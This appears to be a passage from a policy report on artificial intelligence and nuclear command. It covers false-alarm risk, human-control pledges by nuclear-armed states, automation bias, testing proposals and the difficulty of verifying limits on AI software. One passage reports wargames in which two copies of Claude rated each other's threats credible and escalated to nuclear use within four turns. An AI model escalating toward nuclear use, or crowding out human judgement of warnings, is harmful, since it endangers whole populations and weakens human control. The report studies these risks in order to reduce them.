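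The drawback is that the same machine would also act on a false warning. If there is one false alarm a year on average, the chance that one will occur during a month-long crisis is about 8 per cent. Petrov could doubt the alarm he received in 1983, whereas an automatic system would launch. Requiring two independent sensors to agree could cut the risk to less than 0.1 per cent. But this is harder to arrange for a threat triggered by aircraft, because missile-warning satellites are not designed to track them and they routinely fly near borders.

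Even without false alarms, automating a nuclear threat makes defying it much more dangerous. Suppose NATO would cross Putin's red line half the time, and he would then launch 10 per cent of the time. The risk of nuclear use is 5 per cent. If automation cuts the chance of crossing to 41 per cent but makes a launch certain, the risk rises to 41 per cent. An 8 per cent chance of a false alarm raises it to about 46 per cent, and would make the automated threat riskier than the original one even if NATO never crossed the line.

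The Soviet system Perimeter had a different purpose from the system in the British experiment, and a safer trigger. The British experiment's system would respond to a conventional attack that had not yet landed. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as detecting radiation, ground shaking and air pressure changes from nuclear explosions that had already happened. It was meant to ensure retaliation without relying on radar or satellite warning.

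Payne's games also give some reason to doubt that credible threats calm a crisis, though the evidence is a single game. In it, two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended in seven. Each side seems to have concluded that it had to escalate first.

### From playing president to writing the summary

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders are too attached to their own authority to let a machine make nuclear decisions or to follow its advice against their judgement. That is probably right about a president who knows the advice comes from a machine, but it is less reassuring in the case of the Chinese ship, where commanders acted on what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent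 to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI will amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information. Jacobs quotes the researcher Tong Zhao as saying military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short.

The experiments provide little evidence about the work that models are most likely to do, such as summarising satellite reports. Whether a model threatens or recommends nuclear use in a game does not establish whether it would summarise those reports accurately or leave out a crucial doubt. None of the tests gave a model sensor data and asked whether an attack was real, so their evidence on early warning is indirect. The benchmark and Touchent's game bear more directly on the choice of strike options. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety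 case, and that for now such games should be used to find weaknesses in the models.

Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. In one useful version, trained officers would all have ten minutes to assess the same ambiguous reports, and half of the officers would also get a model's summary. The designers would know which attacks were real, so they could count the false alarms each group endorsed and the attacks each group missed, but they could not score a recommendation to launch in the same way.

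## Promises of human control and what they leave open

Nuclear-armed governments have responded to the dangers of AI mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, which hardly anyone wants a machine to make. They are vaguer about software that warns of an attack or ranks strike options, and none limits software that finds another country's missiles.

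### Wording and legal force

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes the main pledges on human control of nuclear weapons. In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear-weapon states. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The paper is a political statement and is not legally binding. The United States made nearly the same promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in 2025. Britain's AI strategy pledges more narrowly that "human political control of our nuclear weapons" will continue however the country uses AI.

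Congress has written part of this into law. According to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the 2025 defence act includes a statement of policy on AI that warns against compromising the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Congress uses a statement of policy to tell the Pentagon what it wants, but such a statement is much weaker than a prohibition. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending government money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

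China had no part in the 2022 paper. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither took on a legal obligation.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the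 AI–Nuclear Nexus* that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Software might catch a false alarm, but the resolution would not have stopped anyone from using it that way, and the three countries had made a similar promise in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani offer the more convincing explanation that nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their behaviour.

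Diplomats made little progress in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In June, UN members held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva, which Klare calls the first such gathering under UN auspices (*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against the one that authorised the exchange (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The American delegation feared a first step towards global control of the technology.

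In September, the American representative at the Security Council rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Some contact continues at a lower level. Horowitz mentions unofficial dialogues on AI safety between American and Chinese experts, and talks between the two countries on incidents at sea.

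On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They said AI could add to the danger in several areas, including early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

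Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, according to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). It told the General Assembly that it was too early to discuss the subject there because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. But in December 2024 General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that "replacing a human is currently impractical" in a decision to use them. His reason was that engineers had not fully worked out AI even for some routine tasks, so his view could change as the technology improves.

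India has no official position either. Its published command rules let only a political council authorise nuclear use, which protects the launch decision but doesn't mention AI. Pakistan has gone further than the other four. In 2024 it joined France, Britain and the United States in endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a document from an international summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. It abstained on the UN resolution partly because the text ignored dangers from AI outside nuclear command systems. That complaint is fair, because India could use AI to find Pakistan's launchers or guide conventional missiles to them.

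Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it controls them would confirm that it does. North Korea voted against the resolution, which is hard to reconcile with the country's 2022 law. That law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks North Korea's command. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have orders to fire, in which case people would still launch the missiles, but without a leader deciding at the time.

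### Four functions, six promises

The table compares each commitment with the functions that matter in a crisis.

| Commitment | Legal force | Decision to launch | Attack warning | Ranking of strike options | Tracking another state's forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US paper, 2022 | None | Covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered on the same condition | No limit |
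| British AI strategy, 2022 | None | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No limit |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | None | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | No limit |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | None | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No limit |
| US defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Covers carrying out the president's order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No limit |
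| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | None | Covered | Covered | Covered where it is part of nuclear command | No limit |

Lin thinks it is unclear whether promises to keep people "in the loop" extend to assessing warnings or recommending targets. The UN resolution's wording is broader, but governments disagree about what nuclear command, control and communications includes. Su and colleagues write that the American definition includes the infrastructure for threat awareness, planning and decisions, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. Two governments could therefore make the same promise but apply it to different systems.

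Even a promise that covered tracking would only require a person to take part in the tracking. A disarming strike would comply with every commitment in the table if software found every enemy launcher, an officer approved each target and a president ordered the attack.

If the strike used conventional weapons, an even looser Pentagon rule would apply, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues describe this as a lower standard than the nuclear promise. International rules are unlikely to raise that standard soon. Talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for up to two more years, after the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed regulation (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

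### What a person can check in three minutes

In the earlier timeline for a missile from Russia, officers had about three minutes between radar confirmation and the end of the leader's briefing. That is enough time to compare the satellite and radar reports, ask whether the sensors are working, find out whether an exercise is under way and consider whether the number of missiles makes sense. American officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 with checks like these.

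Officers cannot work out in three minutes why a machine-learning program classified a track as a missile. Lin explains that such a program's rules are a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. Officers also cannot discover during an alarm that somebody corrupted the training data months earlier, or review the tracks that a filter has discarded. Engineers have to make these checks before a crisis.

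Lin imagines a chain of software that runs from the satellites and radars to a confident recommendation on the leader's screen. The leader decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but the software has supplied all the leader's information. Automation bias makes the leader even less likely to disagree.

Such a person might add little. In the earlier example of a year-long crisis, checking a second, independent sensor raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9 to 91 per cent. If an officer sees only the software's output, and endorses every real alarm and 90 per cent of false ones, an alarm the officer endorses still has only a 10 per cent chance of being real. In both cases the government could truthfully say that a person had confirmed the attack.

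Sometimes the person judging a warning has almost no evidence to check. During fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Radar cannot detect what is inside a missile, so an officer could only guess from the political situation and what India had done so far.

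Human control can also weaken without any change in the rules. FAS warns that people who rely too much on a system may drift from making decisions to watching the system make them. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" because it at least raises the question of what the person is supposed to do, though it has no agreed definition. Russia has rejected the word "meaningful" in talks on autonomous weapons. A more precise promise would guarantee officers evidence that has not passed through the same software and set a minimum time to examine it. Governments that plan to launch on warning might refuse the minimum time, because when a missile's flight is short, it could use up all the time they have.

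### Rules a government can adopt alone

Lin proposes five principles for nuclear-armed states:

1. People should remain the most important element of nuclear command.
2. A government should judge AI together with its forces and doctrine. A false alarm is less dangerous to a country that has no vulnerable silo missiles to fire before they are lost.
3. No government should count on agreements to limit an enemy's AI, because it could not verify them.
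4. Each government can restrict its own risky uses.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for instance by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk.

For the fourth principle, Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Mistakes should have small consequences, and companies should already be doing something similar. People should have time to review the output and known facts to compare it with. The rest of the system should keep working if the AI fails, and there should be a way to contain the worst failure. Predicting when a missile part will wear out fits these conditions well, but judging whether an enemy intends to attack fits them badly because there is no known right answer to test the software against.

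A missile-warning filter falls somewhere in between. Engineers can test it on ordinary launches, and officers can work without it if they keep the direct sensor feeds. But a mistake could be catastrophic, and officers have little time to review its output.

The FAS memo would turn such judgements into standard tests. It recommends that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains American warheads write a common framework for assessing AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions. They would also watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the software to see how it and its operators respond. The memo also proposes that AI specialists from two Pentagon bodies join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for American nuclear forces.

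The test of tired operators is probably the most valuable, because much of the experimental evidence on automation bias comes from members of the public. It is also feasible, since it would need only 300 simulated false alarms. If crews rejected them all, the Pentagon could be 95 per cent confident that they would endorse fewer than one in 100 such alarms. Crews who know they are in a test may be more suspicious than usual, so testers would have to hide the false alarms among routine work. The Pentagon might resist because careful testing would slow its adoption of new models. Even if it agreed, rivals would learn little because the results would almost certainly be secret.

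Both proposals are mainly designed to stop AI from failing. Software that tracks another country's mobile launchers in peacetime would look fairly safe on Lin's list, because analysts have plenty of time to review its output, companies sell similar tools for spotting vehicles, and people could go back to searching the images themselves. It could also pass all three of the memo's tests. But the other country would fear it most if it worked perfectly. Lin and FAS both recognise this danger, but Lin expects no agreement to remove it, and the memo proposes no test for it.

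### Incident rules, hotlines and shared warning

Horowitz suggests that countries agree to keep a person in every nuclear launch decision, even if they use AI for early warning or to watch other states' nuclear forces. This would restrict systems like the Soviet Perimeter but would not slow the search for launchers. Horowitz expects countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign, because an automatic trigger may seem worth the risk to a leader who fears being killed in the first minutes of a war.

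He also mentions possible agreements on human involvement in early warning itself. He worries that a government that fully trusts its software may cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether, leaving nobody like Petrov to doubt an alarm. An agreement could require a minimum crew with access to the original sensor data. Foreign observers could see a staffed warning centre during a peacetime visit, but they could not know whom a government would listen to in a crisis, and few governments would want to reveal what their sensors can detect.

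Horowitz's autonomous incidents agreement would be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between their navies. Countries would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed and report accidents. Each side could compare the notifications with what its own forces saw, but it could not observe how autonomous a drone was, and a government may find it hard to prove that a software error was an accident. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced risk only mildly, and he expects the new one to work best in peacetime.

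A channel for sharing information about small AI incidents is worth having. The models in Payne's simulated crises never explained their accidents to each other. If two governments already used a channel for small incidents, an explanation would be easier to send and to believe. The main reason to refuse to share this information is that it might expose a system's abilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

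Su and colleagues propose dedicated hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. A hotline could not stop a reaction to a missile that lands within 45 seconds, but it could help afterwards, as each government decides what to do next. They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they consider a realistic early goal because no such system is thought to be in operation. The ban would have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, or states could avoid it by calling a system conventional. Russia would have an obvious reason to refuse because it is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

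Sharing warning data would give officers another source to check. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in a warning centre in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors. Later that year the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did.

Shared data is most useful when a third country launches a missile or when a test looks like an attack, and less useful when the country supplying the data is the suspected attacker. That country's government would say it had launched nothing whether or not it had, so the message alone should not change the estimated chance of attack. Raw sensor data is harder to fake than a message, but sharing it reveals what the country's satellites and radars miss.

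### Leaving submarines and launchers alone

Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept general bans on AI, and suggest controlling provocative behaviour instead. Their examples include Australia, Britain and the United States using AI to analyse sonar data and track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, imaging the American naval base at Norfolk. They want rules for safe conduct at sea that would cover autonomous systems, building on a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

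Rules for safe conduct at sea would make collisions and misunderstandings less likely, but a navy could follow them and still track a missile submarine. A stricter agreement would keep foreign attack submarines and underwater drones out of the waters where a country's missile submarines patrol. The protected country could look for violations with its own sensors, though it might miss the quietest intruders. The United States would have strong reasons to refuse such an agreement. Chinese attack submarines could shelter in the protected waters during a conventional war, and American forces would give up a chance to destroy nuclear missiles before they were fired.

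Restraint is even harder to define for mobile launchers. Countries could agree to keep surveillance drones a certain distance from each other's borders, and radar could reveal many violations. But an imaging satellite photographs launchers along with farms, ports and tanks. A country can ask its rival not to search those pictures for launchers, but it cannot check whether the rival complies.

### Verifying a promise about software

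During the Cold War, governments could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines under construction. Lin argues that nothing similar would work for AI, because the important activity happens inside computers, often in civilian buildings. Inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a determined government could disguise the purpose of that code.

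Even with honest access to the code, inspectors might not be able to tell whether an army uses AI to find nuclear launchers. Suppose they find a program that detects vehicles in radar images. The army says it uses the program to find tanks and conventional missiles, which is true. But the same program can find nuclear launchers if it is trained on different images. The army could delete the version trained to find launchers before the inspection and restore a copy an hour later.

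Inspectors could not fully verify a promise to keep launch authority with humans by reading code either, but a rival needs less proof of it. Most leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. A leader who secretly gave it to a computer would risk an accidental war and gain little deterrence, because rivals would not know about the system. Launching also involves crews, codes and exercises, so a rival's intelligence services have people and procedures to watch. The promise is less reliable from a leader who fears a sudden attack on the capital, since an automatic system could then retaliate even if it had failed to deter the attack.

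Cheating on a targeting limit brings a much larger reward. If the two countries in the earlier example agreed to give up software for tracking launchers and one secretly kept a good enough version, that country's threshold for striking first could fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The honest country would not know its forces had become vulnerable. Each government would therefore want proof of the other's compliance before signing, which neither could provide.

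Governments could limit equipment they can count, such as radar satellites, seabed microphones or large drones. Armed forces would resist these limits because they need the same equipment for conventional war. The limits also would not stop software from improving. If a treaty fixed the number of satellites, and better software then raised the chance of destroying each of 50 launchers from 95 to 99 per cent, the expected number of surviving launchers would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 without either side breaking the treaty.
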